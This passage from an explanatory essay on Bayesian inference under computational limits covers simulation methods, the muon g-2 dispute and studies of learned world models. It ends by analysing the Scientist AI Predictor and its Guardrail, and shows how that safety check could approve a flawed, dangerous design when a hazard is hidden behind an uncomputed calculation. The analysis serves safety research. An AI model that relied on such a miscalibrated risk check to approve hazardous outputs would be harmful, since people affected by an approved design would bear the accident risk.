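4. Move to $\theta^*$ with probability $r$, or with certainty if $r$ is above 1. After a move, keep $\hat L^*$. Otherwise stay at $\theta$ and keep the old $\hat L$ without recalculating it.

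To see that the posterior is exact, count the random numbers $Z$ used in the simulations as a further unknown. The program is then an ordinary Metropolis–Hastings algorithm for pairs $(\theta,Z)$, and it visits each pair in proportion to

$$p(\theta)\,q(Z\mid\theta)\,\hat L(\theta,Z).$$

Here $q(Z\mid\theta)$ is the probability of drawing those random numbers. Summing over $Z$ turns the last two factors into the average of $\hat L$, which is $L(\theta)$ because the estimate is unbiased. This leaves $p(\theta)L(\theta)$, the exact posterior before rescaling.

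Suppose models A and B have equal priors and equal likelihoods. We know A's likelihood exactly, but simulation estimates B's as zero nine times in ten and as ten times its true value otherwise. A program that moves between the models accepts a proposed move from A to B one time in ten, when the estimate is high. At B it keeps the high estimate, so it accepts a move back only one time in ten. It therefore correctly spends half its time at each model.

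Some programs estimate both likelihoods afresh at each step. Andrieu and Roberts point out that this variant does not in general produce the right posterior, although it gets closer as the number of simulations per estimate grows. In the example, such a program at B would usually draw a new estimate of zero and leave at once. It would spend only about 10% of its time there, so B would lose most of its credence just because it is hard to simulate.

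The exact method must run long enough to be accurate. A program that starts at A has a 35% chance of never reaching B in its first ten steps, and it can stay in one place for a long time after an estimate that is far too high. Andrieu and Roberts prove that with enough simulations per estimate, the method behaves much like the ideal one that knows every likelihood exactly. But noisy estimates can still keep a reasoner who must stop early from finding a true hypothesis.

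### Where to spend the simulations

Simulation can also tighten a variational bound. An importance-weighted bound draws $K$ sets of hidden values from $q$ and takes the logarithm after averaging:

$$\ln\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(D,z_k)}{q(z_k)}\Big).$$

With $K=1$, its expected value is the ordinary bound. As $K$ grows, the expected value rises towards $\ln p(D)$, however large the original gap was, provided $q$ covers every possible hidden value.

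How fast it rises depends on the hypothesis. In the earlier example, two models had equal evidence but gaps of 0.5 and 5.5 nats. If the logarithms of the terms in the sum are normally distributed, estimating the evidence to within 10% takes about 170 draws for the first model and about six million for the second. Giving both models the same number of draws would leave most of the bias in place.

A program should therefore run more simulations where they could change the result. They are unlikely to matter for a hypothesis that is 100 nats behind with an error of 5, but they could for one that is 3 nats behind with an error of 2. Running four times as many simulations will roughly halve the error. If no run has reproduced the data so far, the estimated likelihood and its apparent error are both zero, so it is safer to report an upper limit on the likelihood until there are more runs.

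### Networks trained on simulations

Some simulators generate data from parameters but provide no usable formula for the probability of a particular result. Simulation-based inference handles these by training a neural network on many pairs of parameters and simulated data. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three versions, in which the network learns the posterior directly, the likelihood, or the ratio of the likelihood to the overall probability of the data. Training is usually amortized, which means that the network is trained once and can then analyse new observations with very little further computation.

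Having too few simulation runs can also lead approximate inference to reject a true model. Suppose a slow simulator of the true hypothesis produces data close to ours once in 100,000 runs, and a fast simulator of its rival does so once in a million. The data then favor the true hypothesis by ten to one. If the budget allows 10,000 runs of the slow simulator and ten million of the fast one, the rival will produce about ten close matches, but there is a 90% chance that the true hypothesis will produce none. If there are none, the output of a network trained on these runs depends on how it extrapolates from more distant examples, even after correcting for the unequal numbers of runs.

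One can concentrate further runs on parameter values that seem to produce data like those observed, as long as the calculation corrects for that choice. One can also test the network on new simulations with known parameters, although a good average score may hide errors in the rare region where the real data lie. Trivedi and Nord write that the credibility of these methods depends on how faithful the simulator is and how well the network generalizes. They describe long-run guarantees for parameters inferred this way as under-explored. They also criticize physicists' habit of training several networks and reporting the spread of their answers as uncertainty when nobody has shown that the spread is calibrated or corresponds to a posterior. Networks trained on the same inadequate set of runs can all make the same mistake.

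### A term for what the simulator leaves out

More runs are no help if the simulator itself is wrong, as it will be if it omits air resistance or turbulence. The best-known treatment is due to Kennedy and O'Hagan, who added a discrepancy term. In Smyl's notation, slightly simplified, a measurement $z$ under conditions $x$ is

$$z=y(x,\theta)+\delta(x)+\varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the simulator's output with parameters $\theta$, $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise, and $\delta$ is an unknown function representing the simulator's systematic error. The function gets a prior, and the data update it together with $\theta$. Without this term, the parameters have to absorb the error. Smyl cites a warning by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan that ignoring the discrepancy can severely mislead inferences about physical parameters.

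The discrepancy term can protect a true theory from the faults of a crude simulator, but it can protect a false theory equally well. Suppose we choose the typical size of $\delta$ after seeing the data. For a single reading that misses the prediction by $m$ standard deviations of the noise, where $m$ is at least 1, the best choice reduces the penalty from $m^2/2$ nats to

$$\ln m+\tfrac12.$$

A miss of 10 standard deviations then lowers the hypothesis's log-likelihood by 2.8 nats instead of 50, and a miss of 100 lowers it by 5.1 instead of 5,000. The larger miss should have ruled the hypothesis out, but it falls behind a rival that predicted the reading exactly by a factor of only 165.

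A flexible discrepancy term $\delta$ also prevents the data from determining the parameters. If the simulator predicts $\theta x$ and $\delta$ can be any straight line, then $\theta=2$ with no discrepancy and $\theta=1$ with $\delta(x)=x$ fit equally well. Only the prior on $\delta$ can separate them, so that prior needs to be based on something other than the misfit. An engineer who leaves out air resistance can estimate roughly how large its effect should be and at what speeds it should vanish. If the required discrepancy is much larger than that, or appears at the wrong speeds, the misfit counts against the rest of the theory.

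### The muon's magnetic moment

Physicists studying the muon, a particle like the electron but 207 times heavier, recently faced the same choice between blaming a calculation and blaming a theory. A muon acts as a tiny magnet whose strength depends on a number $g$. The simplest quantum theory gives $g=2$, and short-lived quantum effects raise it slightly. The excess, $a_\mu=(g-2)/2$, is about 0.00117. All known particles contribute to $a_\mu$, and undiscovered ones might too, so it is a sensitive test of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and of every force except gravity.

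The difficult part of the prediction, hadronic vacuum polarization, comes from the strong force, which binds quarks together. There are two ways to calculate it. The data-driven method infers it from the measured rates at which colliding electrons and positrons produce particles made of quarks. The lattice method computes it from the equations of the strong force on a grid of points in space and time, which takes an enormous amount of computing.

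About twenty years ago, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured the muon's magnetic moment at more than three standard deviations above the Standard Model prediction. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) recounts that lattice calculations were at first too imprecise to help, because their error bars included both the data-driven figure and the value that would match the experiment. In 2021, an experiment at Fermilab confirmed Brookhaven's measurement and raised the discrepancy to 4.2 standard deviations. By then the Budapest–Marseille–Wuppertal collaboration had completed the first lattice calculation precise enough to compete with the data-driven one, and its result was close to the measurement. Whether the measurement conflicted with the Standard Model now depended on which calculation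 was used.

What credence was reasonable in 2021? Let S be the hypothesis that no undiscovered particle has a detectable effect on $a_\mu$, with a prior of 0.9. Suppose that otherwise new particles shift $a_\mu$ up or down by a typical amount of $250\times10^{-11}$, about the size of the 2021 discrepancy. Both numbers are only illustrative. Suppose also that the data-driven calculation has some chance of being off by a similar amount for reasons missing from its error bar. The credence in S then depends mostly on that chance:

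| Chance, judged beforehand, that the calculation is badly off | Credence in S after the 2021 measurement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 83% |

Someone who fully accepted the published error bar should have been almost sure of new physics. Before 2020, with only one precise calculation, a 10% credence in S might have seemed cautious. The lattice result was a good reason to raise it, though the new calculation could have been the faulty one. For 2021, a credence between 50% and 80% seems reasonable, and 1% seems too low.

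Views of both calculations then changed. Other groups independently confirmed the lattice result. The Budapest–Marseille–Wuppertal group repeated its calculation with a finer grid, which took nearly as much computing as the whole 2020 effort, according to *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues, 2024). Stokes and colleagues explain that the group kept its data multiplied by unknown random numbers until it had finished the analysis. This matters because researchers who can see the answer may stop looking for mistakes once it agrees with experiment.

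Meanwhile, the CMD-3 experiment measured the most important production rate used in the data-driven method, and its result differed from those of earlier experiments. CMD-3 had about ten times as many events as most of them. For a part of the calculation that both methods can handle well, Boccaletti and colleagues found that the lattice result differs by 6.2 and 3.5 standard deviations from the figures based on the older experiments KLOE and BaBar, respectively, but by only 1.3 from the figure based on CMD-3. A panel of experts questioned the CMD-3 team at length and found no mistake.

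In 2025 the Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, which publishes the consensus prediction, concluded that the data-driven results now disagreed too much to combine meaningfully, and that there were no scientific grounds for discarding any of them (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*). It used lattice results instead. According to *Precision Muon Physics* (2026), this raised the hadronic term from 6,931 ± 40 to 7,132 ± 61, in units of $10^{-11}$, a shift of five times the old error bar.

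Fermilab's final measurement came out within days of the new prediction. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reported a result consistent with the earlier ones. In the same units, the new world average is 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 and the new prediction is 116,592,033 ± 62. The difference is 38 ± 63, so there is no tension. It disappeared because the calculation changed, as with Clairaut and the Moon. With the old hadronic term and its error, the difference would be 239 ± 44, or about 5.5 standard deviations. Widening the old error bar to the new size without moving the estimate would still have left a difference of 3.8 standard deviations.

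With the same prior of 0.9 and a 10% chance of a bad calculation, the 2025 figures give S a credence of about 97%. The update should start from that prior rather than from the lowered credence of 2021, because the old penalty depended on a hadronic term that the consensus no longer uses. The penalty should be withdrawn in full, just as J's likelihood was replaced once somebody computed the digit of pi.

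The experiment allows a stricter test than the theory has passed so far. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, say that the prediction must become four times more precise to make full use of the measurement. At present, new particles could add $100\times10^{-11}$ to the anomalous moment without a noticeable conflict. The hybrid calculation by Boccaletti and colleagues takes less than 5% of the hadronic term from experiments, in a range where the experiments agree. It reduces the prediction's error to $36\times10^{-11}$, and its result lies half a standard deviation from the measurement. This agreement, with the smaller error, raises the credence in S to about 98%.

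Nobody has yet explained why the older collider experiments disagree with the lattice. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) describes this as a new clash created by the calculations that seem to have settled the old one. *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar conflict in a smaller term, where its lattice result is 4.6 standard deviations from data-driven values that leave out CMD-3. The second calculation suggested that the problem might lie in the collider data. A discrepancy term added to the prediction in 2021 would have removed the conflict with the muon measurement without revealing that possibility.

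## What learned world models do with theories they cannot simulate

In the muon dispute, physicists could name the theory and argue about how much to trust each calculation. A neural network that has learned to predict from data leaves much less to argue about. It may be an excellent world model (an internal model that a system uses to predict what it will observe) and still contain no list of theories and no credence in any of them.

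### Training within a fixed budget

During training, the network reads the start of a sequence and gives probabilities for what comes next. A program compares these probabilities with what actually came next and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the prediction slightly better. Each prediction takes about the same amount of arithmetic, however hard the question. A network with 109 million weights uses each of them about once per prediction, for a total of a few hundred million operations, so it cannot run a theory that needs a trillion operations to predict the next observation. A language model that writes out its reasoning can do more computation, because it goes through its weights again for every word, but the amount of reasoning it can write is also limited.

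A correct theory therefore influences the weights only through consequences that the network can compute within its budget. Suppose we train a network on streams from the pseudorandom generator in hypothesis G, with a new seed for each stream. If the generator is good, the network learns to assign a probability of 0.5 to every bit, as it would for coin tosses. G has had no effect on the network, so there is no credence in G, low or high, to revise if somebody later finds a seed. A reasoner that keeps a list of hypotheses would still have G on the list and could revise its credence.

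A network can also reproduce a theory without using it. A language model trained on textbooks can write down Newton's law of gravitation because so many textbooks print it, but applying the law is a different task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the strength of the gravitational force at ten of them, and asked for the values at the other positions. The prompt did not say that the values were gravitational forces.

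In the printed example, the number is 0.000029 at a distance of 27.0. Anyone who guesses that it is a force can fill in the last row, at a distance of 25.6, by multiplying by $(27.0/25.6)^2$, which gives 0.000032. Most of the models' answers were poor. Applying the law here takes only a short calculation, so the length of the calculation does not explain their failure. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

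### Orbits without forces

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues generated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-weight transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on these orbits alone to predict the next position. Compared with guessing that the planet would stay where it was, the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

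To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, they fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on a new task with fewer examples. A network that already worked with masses and distances should need only a few examples to learn forces. They gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used a program that searches for a simple formula to fit the network's answers. On five random samples of those answers, the program found five different formulas. One was

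$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which does not even mention distance. As a check, they gave a very simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. From its answers, the same program recovered Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it makes up a different law for each sample. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that no simple law fits the network's answers about force. All five samples came from a single fine-tuned network, which computes a single function, so some of the variation between the laws must come from the search program's attempts to describe a messy function.

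A network could also have predicted all the data by learning only about ellipses, without representing forces. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse. Vafa and colleagues generated the positions by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at a given time without calculating any force. The network's success is therefore evidence that the orbits are ellipses, and it supports the inverse-square law only as far as the ellipses do.

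They found something similar with Othello, a board game in which players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board. Networks trained on game records predicted a legal next move more than 99% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong. The wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one, because training had rewarded only the distinctions that mattered for the next move.

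### Looking inside the orbit network

Researchers have since disputed what the orbit network had learned. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found a fault in how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate symbols, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together in space. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not work out the distances on which the force depends.

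Liu and colleagues instead gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions a network could see. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law gives the next position approximately as

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-\frac{GM}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\vec r_t\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

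This calculation needs only two positions, and its last term is the acceleration due to gravity multiplied by $(\Delta t)^2$. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to compute something very like the force, while one that sees 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

The test for which approach a network used measured how well a weighted sum of its internal values could reproduce the force or the ellipse's dimensions. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

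| Positions the network could see | Score for the force | Score for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions made the better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between these networks by their predictions would therefore have picked the one with Kepler's ellipses over the one with Newton's force. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the force would predict better in situations unlike its training data. This is plausible, since the force law still holds when a third body pulls noticeably on the planet, but the ellipses fail.

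Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to the fine-tuning in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They repeated the orbit experiment and first took a weighted sum of the network's internal values, leaving the network unchanged. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After they fine-tuned the network as Vafa and colleagues did, the correlation was 0.05. The stars in the fine-tuning data all had the same mass, and the network's representation of speed and distance had become weaker. Fine-tuning may therefore have destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal.

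Fine-tuning can also create an appearance of knowledge. In a supernova simulation, the original networks predicted badly and a weighted sum showed almost no correlation with the gas's internal energy, but fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. In a simpler simulation of turbulent gas, the network predicted well and, without fine-tuning, yielded the formula $E\approx1.48P$ for the energy in terms of pressure, close to the true $1.5P$.

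A correlation of 0.91 is good evidence that information about force is present, though the average error was still about 25%, and Internò and colleagues chose which layer of the network to read by its score on the same test sets. It is weaker evidence that the network predicts by using the force. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Six networks with random weights, before any training, already contained combinations of internal values whose correlation with a pendulum's energy reached 0.908. (These combinations were more flexible than weighted sums, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

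The same study used a better test, which was to interfere with the predictions. The researchers trained networks on video of a pendulum and looked for a quantity that stayed roughly constant as each network predicted further ahead, as energy does in a frictionless pendulum. The quantity still drifted, and correcting the drift improved predictions 50 steps ahead in every network trained on a frictionless pendulum. Random corrections of the same size usually made the predictions worse. The networks had therefore learned a physical constraint, although their predictions did not fully satisfy it.

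Making the theory part of the forecast helps. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) compared two systems that predict a pendulum's motion from a pair of images. One repeatedly predicted the features of the next image. The other worked out the pendulum's angle and speed from the images, then calculated the motion with a learned energy function and an ordinary equation solver. Over 400 steps, the calculation reduced the typical error in the angle from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. They warn that a network does not necessarily make better long-range forecasts just because a physical quantity can be read from it more accurately.

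### Information that takes computing to use

Classical information theory does not distinguish between information that is present in data and information that somebody can use. An encrypted message may contain full information about the enemy's plans but be useless to anyone without the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) proposes a measure that accounts for this difference. Suppose an observer has a limited set of prediction methods and wants to predict $Y$. Let $L_0$ be the lowest average log loss that any of these methods can achieve without seeing $X$, and $L_X$ the lowest after seeing it. The usable information in $X$ about $Y$ is the reduction in loss, $L_0-L_X$. If the observer can use every possible method, this equals the classical measure.

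The licence plates from an earlier section have seven-digit numbers, about 6.5% of which are prime. Someone who has to guess whether a number is prime without seeing it loses 0.35 bits on average. Someone who sees it and checks whether it is divisible by 2, 3 or 5 loses 0.21 bits, so for them the number carries 0.13 bits of usable information about whether it is prime. Someone who can run a full primality test loses nothing, so for them the same number carries 0.35 bits.

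Now suppose somebody runs the full test and writes "prime" or "not prime" beside each number. The person who can only check three divisors now has 0.35 bits too, though nobody has observed anything new. Under a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information in the classical sense. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that there is no contradiction because processing only makes existing information easier to use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting a message likewise increases its usable information.

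This suggests a way to build a slow theory into a network. If the theory takes a day to run, somebody can run it a few thousand times in advance and train the network on the results. The network can then imitate the theory's output in a fraction of a second. A printed table of logarithms works on the same principle. The method doesn't work for C, because its program needs a thousand years to produce one digit.

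Usable information concerns one chosen question. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much a bounded observer can learn from data in general. Consider all the probability models $P$ that run within some time limit, and pick the one that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$:

$$|P|+\mathbb E\Big[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\Big].$$

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data using the model. Finzi and colleagues call the first term epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can extract, and the second time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer. The area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. If the loss averages half a bit per symbol above its final level for the first million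 symbols and then stays at that final level, the estimate is 500,000 bits.

A thousand bits from the generator in hypothesis G contain almost no epiplexity for a fast observer, who can do no better than treat them as a thousand coin tosses. An observer with unlimited time could describe them with the short generator program and its 128-bit seed. Running the generator has in effect created randomness only for the fast observer.

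Computing can also create structure. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a very short rule. An observer with enough time could predict any later state by applying the rule repeatedly. Without that time, the observer can still learn that certain patterns, such as small "gliders", move across the grid and interact in regular ways. A description of these patterns may be much longer than the rule. So a network that cannot run a theory far enough ahead may learn a catalogue of the theory's visible effects that contains more information than the theory itself. For chaotic systems, whose exact state soon becomes unpredictable, the network may learn how often each kind of state occurs.

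Such a catalogue can be very useful, but it does not indicate whether the theory behind it is true. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure and does not guarantee that the structure will help with a particular new task. Ellipses, for example, describe the orbit of a single planet well but are a poor description of how three bodies of comparable mass move under gravity.

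### The Scientist AI predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Scientist AI" whose central part, the Predictor, aims to answer questions about the world with the credences a Bayesian would hold. The proposed system would predict the effects of actions without having goals of its own. The paper gives requirements and arguments but does not present a working system.

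The training data are statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. A preparatory step separates statements of fact, such as direct measurements, proved theorems and the results of computations, from records that somebody said something. "The Earth is flat" would enter the data only as a claim by a named source. Let $D_n$ be the prepared data and $P_0$ a prior over causal models of the world, each written as a program. The target is the posterior

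$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n),$$

and the Predictor's answer $Q(y\mid x)$ is an approximation to it. The prior they have in mind favours short programs and does not charge for running time. A short but slow theory therefore gets full credit in the target, and any unfairness towards it comes from the approximation.

The Predictor can answer at once, with a single pass through a network, or with help from a second network called the Explainer. The Explainer proposes intermediate statements that bear on the question. The Predictor estimates how likely these are to be true and how likely the answer is in each case, then averages. One of the examples Bengio and colleagues give is a proof sketch. Suppose the Predictor's immediate credence in a conjecture is 0.6, and the Explainer proposes a lemma. If the Predictor gives the lemma a credence of 0.9, and the conjecture 0.95 if the lemma is true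 and 0.4 if it is false, the new answer is

$$0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.4=0.895.$$

This is close to Garber's idea of assigning credences to logical claims. A perfectly coherent reasoner would have answered 0.895 in the first place. The Explainer can help because the Predictor is not coherent, and the longer route gives it a chance to use connections it missed.

Garber's approach left open where the credences should come from, and here they come from training. The exact posterior gives every proved theorem a probability of 1, but the Predictor may give an unproved one 0.7, and Bengio and colleagues interpret the remaining doubt as uncertainty due to limited computing. For empirical questions, a single probability may not show this uncertainty. A predicted risk of 3% may mean that the exact posterior is 3%, or that it is probably near zero but might be 60%. Bengio and colleagues suggest also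 asking the Predictor about statements such as "$P_n(y\mid x)$ is below 0.1", which are mathematical claims that are either true or false. A credence of 0.95 in that statement would leave a 5% chance that the exact posterior is 0.1 or higher, as it might be in the second case. They leave measuring this kind of uncertainty to future work.

One could test such credences, in this system or in a language model, on programs that nobody has yet run. For example, one could ask for the probability that each of a thousand hour-long programs will print an even number, then run them all to check calibration. More reasoning time should move the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without making them less calibrated. The test by Vafa and colleagues asked the language models for numbers rather than credences, so it does not measure calibration. A calibration test can include only programs short enough to run,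 and good calibration on hour-long programs is weak evidence of good calibration on programs that would take a thousand years.

### The assumption of a small error

The argument for the Predictor's accuracy depends on an assumption about its approximation error. Let $Q_t$ be the Predictor after an amount $t$ of training. Bengio and colleagues assume that there are error limits $\delta_t$, shrinking to zero, such that the proportion of questions with

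$$|Q_t(y\mid x)-P_n(y\mid x)|>\delta_t$$

also shrinks to zero, when questions count in proportion to how often users ask them. They derive other results from this. For example, if the error is at most 0.02 and the Predictor answers 0.05, the exact posterior must lie between 0.03 and 0.07.

Hypothesis G shows what the assumption requires. If G has a prior of one in a million and the data are 1,000 bits from the generator, the exact posterior of G is almost 1. A Predictor that cannot find the seed should stay near the prior, so its error is almost 1, the largest possible. For the next bit, the exact posterior is near 0 or 1, but the Predictor's answer is 0.5.

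G does not refute the assumption, because with enough training the Predictor could in principle search all the seeds, and questions about G might be too rare to matter. Bengio and colleagues accept that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on some rare questions. But the assumption can hold for nearly all questions and still fail for every true hypothesis that requires a lot of computation.

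G is also a problem for their definition of caution. At level 0.1, for example, a Predictor is incautious on any question where it answers below 0.05 when the exact posterior is above 0.1, or above 0.95 when the exact posterior is below 0.9. By this definition, a credence of one in a million in G is incautious, even though a bounded reasoner can do no better. To be cautious, the Predictor would have to give at least 0.05 to G and to every similar hypothesis it cannot check, most of which are false.

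The Explainer does not solve the problem, because its proposals would have to include the seed, and a billion different proposals have about one chance in $3\times10^{29}$ of including it. Once somebody else supplies the seed, the generator's output can be added to the data as a computed fact. Proof sketches are also often hard to find but much easier to check. C is harder to handle, because nobody knows of a hint that would shorten its calculation.

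The Explainer should help most when the useful intermediate statement is about the calculation. In 1747 it might have generated the hypothesis that the terms Clairaut had omitted were large enough to double the calculated motion of the apogee. Even modest credence in that hypothesis would have kept Newton's law plausible, but the Predictor would have needed some basis for assigning it, and Euler's judgement pointed the other way.

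### Hazards behind a long calculation

A system may dangerously underestimate the probability of a hazard that only a long calculation would reveal. In the Scientist AI design, the Guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much giving an output would raise the risk of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase is above a threshold, the system gives no answer.

Suppose a company asks about a design for a chemical plant, and the system withholds approval if the chance of a serious accident is above 1%. The design has a flaw that makes an accident 90% likely. A year-long simulation would reveal the flaw, but nobody has run one. One in a thousand designs of this general kind has such a flaw, so the Predictor estimates the risk at 0.09%, and the system approves the design.

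An estimate of 0.09% is well calibrated for a design picked at random, but designs are rarely picked that way. Suppose a planning program compares 10,000 designs and submits the cheapest. About ten have the flaw, and these may well be the cheapest because they leave out an expensive reinforcement that the simulation would show to be necessary. If the program submits one of them, the chance of an accident is close to 90%, while the estimate is still 0.09%. Including how the program chose the design in the Predictor's input would help, since the estimate could then account for what cheap designs tend to leave out.

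Bengio and colleagues' safety guarantee excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or computing. The precautions they suggest include leaving a margin for the approximation error, but the margin has to be small compared with the threshold. If the Predictor's error may be as large as 0.05, no answer can establish that a risk is below 1%, so the system would have to withhold everything. For a threshold of one in a million, the error would have to be below one in a million.

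They also recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large. This works if the Predictor reports high uncertainty, as it might for a design unlike any it has encountered. Here, it would assign 99.9% probability to the exact posterior being below 1%, so the recommendation would not lead to an abstention. A stricter rule would assume the worst result for every unfinished calculation. That rule would block the flawed design, but it would also block the 999 sound designs, because nobody has simulated those either.

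The most direct answer is to compute more, provided that the system does not wait for the estimated risk to cross the 1% threshold first. If an accident would cost £1 billion, a 0.09% risk is an expected loss of £900,000. A £100,000 simulation that would reliably reveal the flaw is therefore worth running, even though the estimated risk is far below 1%. The decision depends on the stakes and the price of the simulation as well as the probability.

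Shared calculations are also a problem for the main safety argument. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors, such as a long series of dangerous steps that the Predictor wrongly judges to be safe. They argue that such coordination is very unlikely unless training selects for it, and they forbid any training signal based on the consequences of the Predictor's answers. Their theorem bounds the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor by

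$$C\times R,$$

where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training loss before training, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply this share. If both are small enough, the danger is remote.

But errors can be coordinated even if nothing selected them. If a thousand answers depend on one uncomputed fact, as all the digits depended on one digit of pi under hypothesis J, a wrong guess about that fact makes all thousand wrong in the same direction. For example, every plant with the same hidden flaw would pass. Bengio and colleagues note that their estimate of how rare dangerous Predictors are becomes weaker if the harmful errors lie in directions where the training loss hardly changes. In theory, their objective penalizes every departure from the exact posterior, but a training program that cannot compute the posterior cannot measure that penalty, so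 it cannot correct the error until somebody does the calculation.
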